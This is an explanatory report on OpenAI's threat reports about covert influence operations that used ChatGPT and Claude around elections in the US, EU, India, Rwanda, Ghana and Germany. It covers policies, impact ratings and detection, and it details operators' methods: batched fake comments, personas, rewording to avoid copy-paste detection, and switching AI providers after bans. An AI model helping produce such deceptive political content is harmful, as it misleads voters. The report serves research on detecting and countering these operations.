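# Election findings in OpenAI's threat reports, 2024 to 2025

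## What did OpenAI commit to before the 2024 elections, and how does it rate influence operations?

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E. Since 2024 it has published threat reports, which describe accounts it banned for malicious use and how their operators used its models. Many of the cases are covert influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Several of these operations posted about elections, including in the United States, the European Union, India, Rwanda, Ghana and Germany.

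About 50 countries held elections in 2024, the first major election year since generative AI had become widely available. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) put the expected turnout at more than 2 billion people. OpenAI responded to the elections by issuing rules in January and, from May, publishing reports on influence operations that had broken them.

### The policy of January 15, 2024

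OpenAI (2024) set out its election policy in its post *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections*. The policy aimed to prevent abuse, show where AI-made images came from, and direct voters to official information.

Most of the prohibitions fall under preventing abuse. OpenAI did not allow people to build applications for political campaigning or lobbying because it did not yet know how effective its tools might be at personalized persuasion. It barred chatbots that pose as real people, such as candidates, or as institutions, such as a local government. It also barred applications that deter people from voting, whether by misstating voting times, locations or eligibility, or by claiming that a vote is meaningless. DALL·E was to decline requests for images of real people, including candidates.

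These rules applied to developers building on OpenAI's technology. The company's general usage policies also covered ordinary ChatGPT users, and they banned campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". Jesse McCrosky, an independent researcher working with Mozilla, tested this ban on the day the election policy was published. Using an ordinary paid ChatGPT subscription and no special prompting tricks, McCrosky got personalized campaign ads about the US election in about five minutes (Mozilla, 2024).

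McCrosky inferred that OpenAI had neither trained the model to refuse such requests nor told it to in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. McCrosky allowed that moderators might still have been reviewing conversations afterwards, though OpenAI had not reacted by the time the post went up. One test on one day is weak evidence about a year of enforcement, but it suggests that the model itself did little to uphold the campaign rule at the start, so much of the enforcement depended on OpenAI noticing offenders afterwards. The threat reports document this later enforcement.

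OpenAI attached digital credentials to images from DALL·E 3, then its newest image model. The credentials follow an industry standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and use cryptography to record how an image was made. OpenAI was also working on a classifier that estimates whether DALL·E made a given image, and by May it had begun giving researchers early access. These measures do little for text, which made up most of what the influence operations in OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) generated. Those operations generated images only occasionally.

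To provide voter information in the United States, OpenAI worked with the National Association of Secretaries of State, a nonpartisan body of public officials, and ChatGPT sent people who asked where or how to vote to CanIVote.org. Before the European Parliament elections, ChatGPT sent people with similar questions to the Parliament's own site. From November 5, the day of the US election, people who asked ChatGPT for results saw a message encouraging them to check the Associated Press, Reuters or their election board.

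### What the November figures count

On November 8, OpenAI added some figures to the policy page. In the month before the election, about 1 million ChatGPT responses directed people to CanIVote.org. On Election Day and the day after, about 2 million responses directed people to news sources for the results. OpenAI also estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before Election Day.

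These numbers measure how often the safeguards were triggered. They count responses and requests rather than people, so one user who asked ten times for a picture of Trump could account for ten refusals. OpenAI gave no totals for comparison, so an outsider cannot work out what share of voting questions got the link, how many people followed it, or how many image requests got past the safeguards. A refusal also doesn't show the user's motive, so the 250,000 would include both someone who wanted Biden on a birthday card and someone who wanted a forged arrest photograph. People whom ChatGPT refused could also try another company's image generator.

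The figures tell us even less about covert influence operations, since an operation can generate 200 comments about immigration without requesting a picture of a candidate. The update gave no count of these operations. OpenAI said only that it had not seen US election operations attract viral engagement or build sustained audiences through its models.

### How the rules stood by October 2026

OpenAI had changed its rules on campaigning by the US midterm elections of 2026. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which OpenAI updated on October 20, prohibits anyone from using the company's products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. But campaigns may use them for work that a human directs, such as internal briefings, planning, everyday writing, translation and compliance.

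In 2024 the question was whether a use counted as campaigning, but now it is closer to how much material is produced and whether a person is directing the work. The newer test is probably more realistic, since campaign staff write emails like everyone else. But the announcement gives no number for "scaled", and the wording leaves unclear whether a handful of tailored ads like McCrosky's would qualify.

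Other parts of the policy became stricter or more elaborate. OpenAI does not accept political ads on its platform. Requests for images that depict election interference or may discourage voting now produce cartoon-style pictures, which viewers are less likely to mistake for documentary evidence. OpenAI's images carry an invisible watermark, SynthID, alongside the C2PA credentials because the watermark can survive a screenshot. ChatGPT gets voting rules from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local officials, and vote counts for the United States and Brazil from the Associated Press. OpenAI still bans election interference, discouraging voters, and deceiving people about the origin of AI-generated content.

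### The threat reports

OpenAI says it began reporting publicly on abuse in February 2024. Its first report on covert influence operations, published on May 30, covered five cases and was announced in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). Further reports came in August and October 2024, in February, June and October 2025, and in February and June 2026. The company's own investigators write them. Ben Nimmo and Michael Flossman signed the October 2024 report, and Nimmo, Albert Zhang, Matthew Richard and Nathaniel Hartley signed the February 2025 report. By October 2024, OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, including hacking groups, and it described its published case studies as a sample.

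Each case study follows a fixed layout and ends with an assessment of impact. In May 2024 the headings were actor, behavior and content. This is known as the ABC framework, which OpenAI credits to Graphika, a company that investigates online networks. By October, OpenAI had replaced "content" with "completions", meaning the text or images that a model returns in response to a user's request.

A minor case from the October report gives the idea. OpenAI called it Corrupt Comment:

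- **Actor:** a small cluster of activity that reached the models through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI did not say who was behind it.
- **Behavior:** inauthentic accounts (accounts that misrepresent who runs them) posted English comments on X under posts by leading members of the Anti-Corruption Foundation, which the late Russian activist Alexei Navalny founded. Many of the posts they replied to were in Russian.
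- **Completions:** reworded versions of much the same criticism, chiefly that the foundation lacked transparency.
- **Impact:** most of the accounts had no followers and drew no replies.

The switch from "content" to "completions" fits what OpenAI can see. A social media company sees posts and the likes, shares and replies they get. OpenAI sees what its users asked for and what the model gave them, but has to search for the same words elsewhere on the internet. It acknowledged in May 2024 that it does not always know how people distribute what its products generate. The first three headings therefore rest largely on OpenAI's own records, while the impact heading depends on the posts the investigators managed to find.

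### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations on a scale that Nimmo devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, before he worked at OpenAI. Investigators who uncover an operation seldom have reliable information on what it is trying to achieve, let alone whether it succeeded. *The Breakout Scale* therefore proposed counting the platforms the material is on and the communities it reaches, which anyone can observe from the moment of posting.

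Nimmo later explained both terms in an essay for a Carnegie Endowment collection by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news or other content from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Platforms include social networks, traditional media and the statements of celebrities. The definitions in the table below come from the Brookings paper and the examples from the Carnegie essay.

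| Category | What places an operation there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | Twitter bots that repost one another while nobody else does |
| Two | It stays in one community across several platforms, or reaches several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly to silence |
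| Three | It spreads across several social media platforms and reaches several communities | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked it up in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other high-profile people amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, unveiling trade documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
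| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an influence operation had run |

Suppose a consultancy secretly runs twenty accounts on X before a mayoral election, all claiming that one candidate plans to close the town's hospital. While only those accounts repost the claim, the operation is in Category One. It moves to Category Two if the consultancy also pastes the posts onto Facebook and TikTok but nobody reacts, or if the claim stays on X but catches on among both nurses and football supporters. It reaches Category Three when both groups are passing the claim around on both X and Facebook, and Category Four when a regional newspaper quotes two of the posts without checking who wrote them. It reaches Category Five when the rival candidate repeats the claim in a debate, and Category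 Six when the health ministry orders a review of the hospital because of it.

The scale rates how far an operation spreads and doesn't require evidence that any voter changed their mind. In the Carnegie essay, Nimmo calls this "potential impact", reasoning that an operation can only affect people who see it. Going unseen is therefore a sign of failure, but reaching an audience is not enough to count as success. A partisan page with thousands of followers can be in Category One if everyone who reads it already agrees with it.

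The highest rating in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) was Category Four. It went to an actor, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles critical of the United States. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published the articles, in at least one case as sponsored content. OpenAI gave this rating because the sites had a wide readership, although it could not establish how many people had engaged with the articles.

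The October 2024 report placed all four of the election-related networks it had counted that year in Category Two. OpenAI tends to describe this category as activity on several platforms with no breakout to authentic audiences, but Nimmo's definition also covers activity that stays on one platform and reaches authentic audiences there. The same report gave a Two to Bet Bot, a gambling spam network that stayed on X but drew some real people into conversation. An operation's category can also change. Secondary Infektion was a Two for almost its entire run, until Corbyn held up its documents weeks before a general election.

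The Breakout Scale is also less suited to operations that don't seek a wide audience. In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a paid service had used its model Claude to run inauthentic personas for political clients. Anthropic called for additional frameworks to evaluate operations that work by building relationships and joining communities. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, builds on that criticism, arguing that the scale suits operations that seek virality but is limited for those that don't need wide exposure.

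According to OpenAI (2026), Nimmo is now principal investigator on its Intelligence and Investigations team and previously worked at Graphika and Meta. He invented the scale and now applies it for the company whose models the operations used. The criteria are public, so an outsider who finds the same posts can check a rating. Finding the posts is harder, because OpenAI chooses which screenshots and web domains to publish, and only OpenAI and the operators have the other model outputs that would identify them.

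## What did OpenAI find on elections in the United States, the European Union and India?

OpenAI's October 2024 report counted four networks with election content, and only the one in Rwanda posted solely about elections. STORM-2035, from Iran, wrote about Gaza and Israel as well as American politics. A2Z mostly praised the government of Azerbaijan. Zero Zeno, run by an Israeli firm, mostly posted about the war in Gaza and arguments over it abroad. OpenAI measured the reaction to each operation as a whole, so its figures are only a rough guide to the reaction to the election posts.

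### United States: STORM-2035

OpenAI's lead came from Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024), released on August 9. Microsoft described four websites that posed as news outlets and attributed them to an Iranian network it calls Storm-2035. The four sites were part of a larger campaign that had been running since at least 2020 and included more than a dozen sites for French, Spanish, Arabic and English readers.

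The sites targeted readers at opposite ends of American politics. Nio Thinker catered to liberals and called Donald Trump a "raving mad litigiosaur". Savannah Time claimed to be a trusted source of conservative news in Savannah. A third site, EvenPolitics, had already covered the 2022 midterms. That year X removed a network of fake accounts promoting it, but the site was still publishing about ten articles a week in 2024. Microsoft also found signs that the operators were using AI tools to reword articles stolen from American publications.

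OpenAI then looked for the same people among its own users. *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), which OpenAI posted on August 16, announced that the company had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that week. OpenAI's October report dates the ban to late August, which cannot be right because the company had already announced it by then. Nimmo told reporters that OpenAI had found the accounts with its own tools, some built since May, according to Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024).

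The operators used ChatGPT to write articles and short comments. The articles were in English, typically 700 to 900 words long, and the operators published them on five websites posing as progressive or conservative outlets. One headline explained why Kamala Harris had picked Tim Walz as her running mate, and another accused X of censoring Trump's tweets. The comments were in English and Spanish and appeared on more than a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. The operators produced some of them by asking ChatGPT to rewrite comments that other people had posted. One X persona used the hashtag #DumpKamala, and another used #DumpTrump.

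Between political posts, the accounts commented on beauty and fashion, perhaps to look like ordinary people or to attract followers. OpenAI checked pictures from some of these posts with its DALL·E 3 classifier, which indicated that DALL·E 3 had not generated them. The operators also asked ChatGPT how to get more engagement on social media.

After Microsoft exposed the websites, one user asked for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI did not find the article online. It may have been propaganda that nobody posted, or the user may have wanted to show it to a superior.

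The advice on engagement doesn't seem to have helped. Most of the posts OpenAI identified got few or no likes, shares or comments, and it found no sign that people shared the articles on social media. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Two. Microsoft had not seen significant amplification of the websites on social media either, but warned that it might begin closer to election day.

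OpenAI and Microsoft reached the same view from different data, which is stronger evidence than OpenAI's finding alone. But both companies were looking at social media, so their findings would miss a reader who found Savannah Time through a search engine and never shared it. Microsoft thought that the operators reworded stolen articles partly to draw visitors from search engines. Neither company published visitor numbers for the sites.

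#### The Scottish connection

The Instagram account posed as a supporter of Scottish independence, an odd sideline for an operation interested in Trump and Harris. After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta disabled the account and told Axios that it was linked to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland. Meta's *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022) records the end of that campaign: in December 2021 the company removed eight Facebook accounts and 126 Instagram accounts. It traced them to individuals in Iran, some of whom had a background in teaching English as a foreign language. (OpenAI's case study gives the date as December 2022, apparently by mistake.)

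Nobody had publicly connected the Scottish campaign with STORM-2035 before. The only evidence for the link is one account and Meta's assertion, but it suggests that at least some of the people involved were running such campaigns before ChatGPT existed and continued after losing more than a hundred accounts.

The operation probably continued after OpenAI's ban. In June 2025, OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) described a new round of activity. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Persian and asked for tweets in English or Spanish, usually a dozen at a time. They posted the tweets from X accounts that claimed to belong to residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. Many of the profile pictures showed young women with their faces hidden behind a phone, and some of these pictures seem to have come from Pinterest.

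The American election was over by then, and the tweets were about Latino rights, Scottish independence, Irish reunification, Palestinian rights, Venezuela and Cuba. In other tweets, the operators boasted that Iran's military strength had forced Washington to negotiate. They now kept their work on different topics more separate, but not completely. One account that normally wrote in English about Scotland posted in Spanish about airstrikes on Khan Younis.

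A typical tweet got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI rated this round Category One, down from Category Two. The operation had shrunk to a single platform, which was enough to lower the rating. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the public had become less interested, since it had shown little interest the first time.

Other Iranian operators have found larger audiences. In August 2026, Meta removed an Iran-based network whose Instagram meme accounts had about 79,400 followers, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

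### European Union: A2Z

OpenAI found A2Z through its own investigation and banned it in early June 2024, shortly before the European Parliament elections. It said the operation originated in the US but did not name anyone behind it. The range of topics suggested a business working for several clients. Besides praising Azerbaijan, the accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a stable place to invest and discussed cryptocurrency, ecology and the benefits of AI. They posted in at least eleven languages, including Persian, Armenian, Polish and Turkish.

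A2Z used OpenAI's models for nearly every step of running fake accounts that commented on other people's posts, according to OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024). The models wrote the accounts' biographies, analyzed the posts, drafted replies in the right language and proofread them. The operation then posted the replies on X or Facebook. OpenAI identified about 150 matching accounts and thought there were probably hundreds.

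In one Turkish thread, an A2Z account kept up an argument with two real people about the legacy of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. It ended by urging them not to "get caught up in wrong information" (in translation).

Election material was a small part of the output. The operation generated comments about the European Parliament elections in France and about politics in Italy, Poland, Germany and the United States. Some of its French-language Facebook accounts criticized President Emmanuel Macron and supported the National Rally, the main French far-right party. A German comment praised an interview with Alexander Jungbluth, a far-right AfD politician, and said the EU should worry about its internal affairs. Several personas used domestic complaints like these to argue that their country should stay out of matters such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

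The A2Z operation took no consistent position on the United States. One of its X accounts posed as a liberal and attacked Trump, while another of its accounts urged people to support him "more than ever".

The accounts had few followers and drew few reactions. The most popular account OpenAI found on X had 222 followers, and most had around 15 to 25. Some had paid for X's blue checkmark. On Facebook, OpenAI saw at most 36 reactions to a post, and zero to five was typical. The operation also generated images in the style of 1930s posters to attract attention, but posts with these images typically drew no more than five reactions.

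OpenAI nevertheless placed A2Z at the top end of Category Two, with a risk of reaching Category Three. The operation had few followers, but real people had replied to it on two platforms and in several languages. Even those who replied to disagree had seen its posts.

#### Why one ban stopped so much

OpenAI thought that an operation of this size would once have needed a large team of human trolls, who cost money and might talk to journalists. A2Z avoided both problems by giving the work to a model, but it then depended on one supplier. While a troll farm that loses its translator still has its writers, A2Z used the model for biographies, analysis, writing and proofreading, and lost all four on the day OpenAI closed its access.

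The accounts OpenAI had identified stopped posting and stayed inactive throughout the election periods in the EU, Britain and France. Of the three cases, this one gives the clearest sign that an AI company's ban changed what voters might have seen, although the audiences were so small that voters would not have seen much anyway. The ban may not have been the only cause, because OpenAI had also shared information with other companies. OpenAI could also only report on the accounts it knew about.

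Some accounts resumed posting in late August, after less than three months of silence. A few of the new posts looked AI-generated but had not come from OpenAI's models. An operation that relies on AI is easy to interrupt, but its operators can switch to another AI provider.

#### The same actor on Claude

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reported that A2Z's operator had also used a competitor's model. It linked the operator to an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year. OpenAI said Anthropic's reporting had made the connection possible, but did not give the evidence for it.

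Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a paid influence service that used Claude to run personas for political clients in several countries outside the United States, through more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote the accounts' comments, as OpenAI's models had done for A2Z, but it also decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. It wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images. Anthropic thought the clients' messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but had not confirmed that a state was involved.

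Anthropic's finding on reach sounds much larger than OpenAI's. Anthropic reported that the operation had "engaged with" tens of thousands of authentic accounts, though none of its content went viral. This could mean that tens of thousands of real people answered or shared the posts, which would give the operation far greater reach than A2Z. It could also mean that the bots merely liked or replied to that many people, which would be less impressive, because a hundred accounts that each approached ten new people a day would get to 30,000 in a month even if everyone ignored them. Anthropic's announcement gives no follower counts or reactions that would settle which is right.

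According to Anthropic, the accounts promoted moderate political views and sought long-term engagement rather than virality, so the lack of a viral post is weak evidence that they failed. Anthropic's announcement mentions no particular election, and there is little basis for counting this as a second European election operation. The case does show that one company's ban may reveal little about what an operator does next. OpenAI's statement about election operations covers only what they achieved through its own models, so it excludes anything A2Z's operator achieved with Claude.

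### India: Zero Zeno

OpenAI identified the company behind its third case as STOIC, a political campaign management firm in Israel. It named the operation Zero Zeno, with "Zeno" for the founder of Stoic philosophy and "Zero" for how little engagement the operation got.

Outside researchers had already found parts of the operation. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online manipulation, published findings in February and March 2024 on fake accounts that attacked the UN agency for Palestinian refugees and warned Canadians about radical Islam. These findings led Meta to the accounts on its own platforms, according to its first-quarter *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI also cited the lab's research but did not say what had first led it to STOIC's accounts.

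*Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) describes how the firm used OpenAI's models to write web articles and comments, which appeared on Instagram, Facebook, X and four websites posing as activist groups. The firm also used the models to invent people, specifying details such as age, gender and location. It asked for information about real people in Israel who had commented on the Histadrut, the country's trade union federation, but the models refused to supply personal details.

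The accounts often replied to one another's posts, using text from the same operation for both posts and replies, probably to create the impression of an audience. This was less convincing when two accounts with the same profile picture replied to the same post. Their replies to real people were often off topic. Under a post about Trump's taste in music, for example, one account complained that Qatar was "buying up" America.

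STOIC reused accounts when it took up a new subject. Over four days in early May, one X account published a post that seemed meant to establish its persona, then posted about Canada, then about India. The comments about India, made during the country's general election, criticized the BJP, the governing party of Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and praised the opposition Congress party. OpenAI stopped this activity less than 24 hours after it began, but disclosed it only on May 30, when voting was nearly over. The BJP complained about the delay.

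The 24 hours apply only to India. The rest of the operation had been running for at least three months, so people had had time to react to it. OpenAI found little or no engagement except from the operation's own accounts, and rated the operation Category Two. It cautioned that the engagement figures might be incomplete because X and Meta had already disabled many of the accounts.

Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages, one Group and 32 Instagram accounts. About 500 accounts followed the Pages and about 2,000 followed the Instagram accounts. Some of these followers may have been fake, since the operation seemed to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Real users who replied to the operation's comments often called them propaganda. Meta banned STOIC and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

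These findings don't show how the Indian campaign would have done if it had continued. OpenAI did not say how many comments about India it found or whether anyone in India responded, and the campaign had less than a day to attract a response. The quick ban counts in favor of OpenAI's detection, but the case adds very little evidence on whether AI-written election comments can find an audience.

STOIC also appeared to be preparing a campaign aimed at Ghana, which was due to elect a president and parliament that December. OpenAI gave no details of the preparations and did not say whether they concerned the election.

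## What did OpenAI find on elections in Rwanda, Ghana and Germany?

In Rwanda, Ghana and Germany, OpenAI found operations that treated an election as a main subject, whereas elections were a sideline for STOIC and A2Z. Its figures for likes, shares and followers for these operations therefore come closer to measuring how much attention election material received. Outside researchers also looked for covert campaigning in all three countries, and their findings give some idea of how much OpenAI missed.

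### Rwanda: tweets for the ruling party

Three days before Rwanda's election on July 15, 2024, Morgan Wack, a political scientist at Clemson University, called the result a foregone conclusion in *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (The Conversation, 2024). President Paul Kagame had won over 98% of the vote in 2017. Wack blamed the lack of competition largely on the expulsion of opposition candidates, the harassment of journalists and the assassination of critics.

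In early July, OpenAI banned a set of ChatGPT accounts in Rwanda that were being used to write tweets for Kagame's party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF). OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) links the activity to unnamed individuals there. The users asked ChatGPT for batches of short comments about the benefits the party had brought, mostly in English but also in French and Kinyarwanda. The comments typically included two or three hashtags, such as #RPFOnTop and #ToraKagame24 ("tora" means "vote").

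Various X accounts then posted the comments. Some posted hundreds of tweets an hour, and sometimes many accounts posted the same tweet. After the first bans, OpenAI found new ChatGPT accounts producing similar material and banned those too.

OpenAI found at least thousands of these tweets. None had more than nine replies, likes or shares, and many had none. By that measure the operation failed, but the hashtags may have mattered more than the individual tweets. If enough accounts use a hashtag, X lists it as a trend, and people who follow none of those accounts can see it. During the investigation, some of the network's hashtags were at times among the top ten trends in Rwanda.

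The RPF's official account, which had over 300,000 followers, was also posting #ToraKagame24. OpenAI therefore said that public information was not enough to determine how much the AI-written tweets had contributed to the trends. X might be able to work it out from its own records.

The Rwandan network may have reached more people than its engagement figures suggest, because even tweets that nobody likes can help a hashtag trend. OpenAI's case study rated the network "potentially" Category Two because the hashtags may have reached new audiences, but the summary at the front of the same report omits "potentially".

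#### The Clemson study

OpenAI's first lead was *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024), a study from Clemson's Media Forensics Hub, which monitors the internet for coordinated influence operations. The researchers had been watching the reaction to "Rwanda Classified", a series of reports that the journalism network Forbidden Stories and its partners published at the end of May. The series examined the suspicious death of John Williams Ntwali, a Rwandan journalist who had criticized the government. Accounts supporting Kagame flooded the discussion on X.

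Wack and colleagues identified at least 464 accounts in the network, many of them active since January. Together, the accounts had produced over 650,000 messages, an average of about 1,400 each.

Researchers usually find such networks by searching for identical text, which they call "copypasta". This network rarely repeated itself word for word because its operators used ChatGPT to reword the same points. But some posts included the instructions given to the model, and these careless mistakes, along with regular posting patterns, helped the researchers trace related accounts. More careful operators would have been harder to find, so the count of 464 is best read as a minimum.

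OpenAI noticed another weakness in the method. There are only so many ways to praise a party in one sentence, so the more versions a model writes, the more they resemble one another. That similarity could help investigators, although a prompt left in a tweet is easier to use as evidence.

OpenAI's "thousands" of tweets and Clemson's 650,000 messages differ partly because they count different things. Clemson's total covers everything the accounts posted, and Wack described ChatGPT as only one of the tools behind it. Most of the messages were also unrelated to the election. Africa Confidential reported that just over half supported Rwanda's position on the conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to VOA, the American broadcaster, seven of the twenty most used hashtags targeted the Congolese president, Félix Tshisekedi. Wack saw several of the accounts promoting election hashtags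 only in the last few weeks before the vote.

The network OpenAI described, by contrast, posted only about the election. Most likely, either the banned ChatGPT accounts supplied only part of what the wider network posted, or OpenAI began looking after the operators had turned to the campaign. In either case, someone who read only OpenAI's report would mistake a propaganda effort that was already months old for a burst of election spam.

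Wack expected the posts to serve as evidence that Kagame was popular and the election legitimate, which may explain why the operation campaigned so hard when Kagame was certain to win. An operation with that aim can succeed without changing anyone's vote, and counting likes and replies would not show whether it had succeeded.

OpenAI's bans also left the X accounts in place. *The Kagame regime has maintained its disinformation habit*, by Forbidden Stories, describes an account that Clemson had named in June 2024 and that was still posting months after the election. The account called for the resignation of South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, in a post with three images from Grok, the AI model built into X. Whoever ran it had found another source of AI content, though one account is not much evidence about the other 463.

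### Ghana: Empowering Ghana

STOIC had apparently been preparing a campaign for Ghana in the spring of 2024. Based on the published evidence, a different company ran the operation that OpenAI disrupted there in November. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) linked it to DigitSol, a firm with offices in Ghana and the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI did not say whether DigitSol had a client.

The operation supported Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia, the governing party's presidential candidate, and criticized the opposition candidate, former President John Mahama. It ran a website called Empowering Ghana, which it presented as the site of a youth initiative. The site covered only Ghana but listed a street address in Australia and a phone number that appeared to be invalid. It linked to accounts of the same name on Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, TikTok and WhatsApp.

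The operation used ChatGPT to write articles for the site, many of the social media posts, and the comments underneath them, so the apparent audience response came from the operation itself.

#### How OpenAI discounted the numbers

Empowering Ghana looked successful on Instagram, where it had about 900,000 followers and many of its posts had 30 to 32 comments, all in favor of Bawumia.

The operators regularly asked ChatGPT for sets of 30 short comments praising, for example, one of Bawumia's policies. A single account would then post the whole set. OpenAI checked the comments against its own records and sometimes found all 30 under one Empowering Ghana post. If such a post had 32 comments, at most two came from anyone else. OpenAI concluded that most of these posts had probably received between zero and two authentic comments.

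An outsider would have found this harder to establish. Someone looking at Instagram might have noticed that one account with no profile picture had posted 30 gushing comments, but would not have known that somebody had requested them in batches of 30.

Instagram's transparency settings showed that 54% of the followers, or about 486,000 accounts, also followed one particular account about Australian legislation. OpenAI considered it very unlikely that so many people were interested in both Ghana's election and Australian lawmaking. It thought somebody had probably inflated the following artificially, though it could not be certain. OpenAI did not say whether the Australian account was connected to the Australian address on the website.

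The overlap casts doubt on a little over half of the followers but doesn't explain the other 414,000 or so. Judging by the comments, few of those seem to have been paying attention either. If one follower in 10,000 had commented on a post, it would have had 90 comments.

The other accounts were much smaller. In January 2025 the X account had 1,535 followers and the YouTube channel had just over 1,500 subscribers. Typical tweets drew single-digit or low double-digit engagement. OpenAI found no mainstream media coverage that amplified the operation, and placed it in Category Two. It gave no audience figures for Facebook, TikTok or WhatsApp, so the assessment covers only half the services the operation used.

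Even so, this is the most careful impact assessment among OpenAI's election cases. It is also a reason to distrust large follower counts elsewhere, because a firm that sells influence has an incentive to make its work look popular to the client, whatever voters think of it.

OpenAI dates its disruption of Empowering Ghana to November, but the operation's website and social media accounts seem to have kept posting until December 8, the day after the vote. The operators may have had a stock of finished material when they were banned, written the later posts themselves or used another model. OpenAI did not say which. Empowering Ghana apparently stopped because the election was over, whereas A2Z had stopped posting after losing access to OpenAI's models. Bawumia had lost the election and conceded to Mahama.

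#### NewsGuard's 171 accounts

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, found a second group of 171 fake accounts supporting Bawumia on X, as Dimitriadis announced in *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation*. NewsGuard published the finding on November 12, 2024, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 866*, and the accounts had been active since February.

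Rest of World's *Phony X accounts are meddling in Ghana's election* (2024) explains how NewsGuard recognized the accounts. They often posted ten or more times a day at predictable intervals, mostly between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Ghana time. Their profile pictures looked AI-generated, and their names included "Patriot" and "Netflix Series&Movies". They praised Bawumia under hashtags such as #Bawumia2024 and called Mahama a drunkard, which he has denied.

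NewsGuard ran posts from the accounts through Pangram Labs' detector, which rated it "highly likely" that ChatGPT had written them. That rating is weaker evidence than OpenAI had for Empowering Ghana, where it could check its own records. NewsGuard gave its findings to OpenAI, which did not respond when Rest of World asked about them.

The 171 accounts and Empowering Ghana supported the same candidate and both came to light in November, but neither OpenAI nor NewsGuard connects them. OpenAI's case study describes branded accounts with many commenters under their posts, while NewsGuard describes accounts that posted on their own and promoted hashtags. OpenAI named its outside sources in the Rwandan and Iranian cases but none for Ghana. If the networks were separate and Pangram's detector was right, OpenAI's case study covers only one of at least two operations that used ChatGPT in that election.

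NewsGuard's findings on engagement were similar to OpenAI's. It found that most likes and reposts came from other accounts in the network. Dimitriadis said the accounts had added nothing new to Ghana's political debate, because their hashtags and talking points were already popular. As in Rwanda, though, the network's effect was hard to isolate. Thousands of accounts promoted those hashtags every day, and Dimitriadis thought it very difficult to separate the network's contribution from everyone else's.

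Fact-Check Ghana's *Inside the hashtag cold wars* describes coordinated networks on X during the same election and presents the 171 bots as adding to a problem that human users had already created. Vice-President Bawumia was also a target of deception. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, examined a supposedly secret recording in which a voice presented as his called voters gullible, and found that it did not match his natural speech.

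When Rest of World published its article, X had suspended two of the 171 accounts and restricted two more, leaving 167 free to post.

### Germany: Helgoland Bite

Germany held a federal election on February 23, 2025. OpenAI's *Operation “Helgoland Bite”* (June 2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that seemed to originate in Russia, wrote in German about the election, and criticized the United States and NATO. OpenAI did not attribute the operation to the Russian state or say whether it banned the accounts before or after the vote.

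The name comes from a Telegram channel called "Nachhall von Helgoland" ("Echo of Helgoland", after a German island in the North Sea). The channel claimed to be an independent, locally run German news source and had 1,755 subscribers.

An X account with an AI-generated profile picture had a larger audience, with over 27,000 followers. It frequently posted content generated with ChatGPT in support of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), Germany's main far-right party. One tweet said Germany would urgently need a "DOGE ministry", named after Elon Musk's cost-cutting project in Washington, once the AfD took office.

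The operators also asked ChatGPT for public information on German opposition activists and bloggers, including how to contact them. They used it to translate short texts, which read like chat messages, from Russian into German. Some seemed to be about when to post, and others mentioned payments. This suggests that Russian speakers were coordinating with somebody who read German, and perhaps paying them, although OpenAI did not draw that conclusion.

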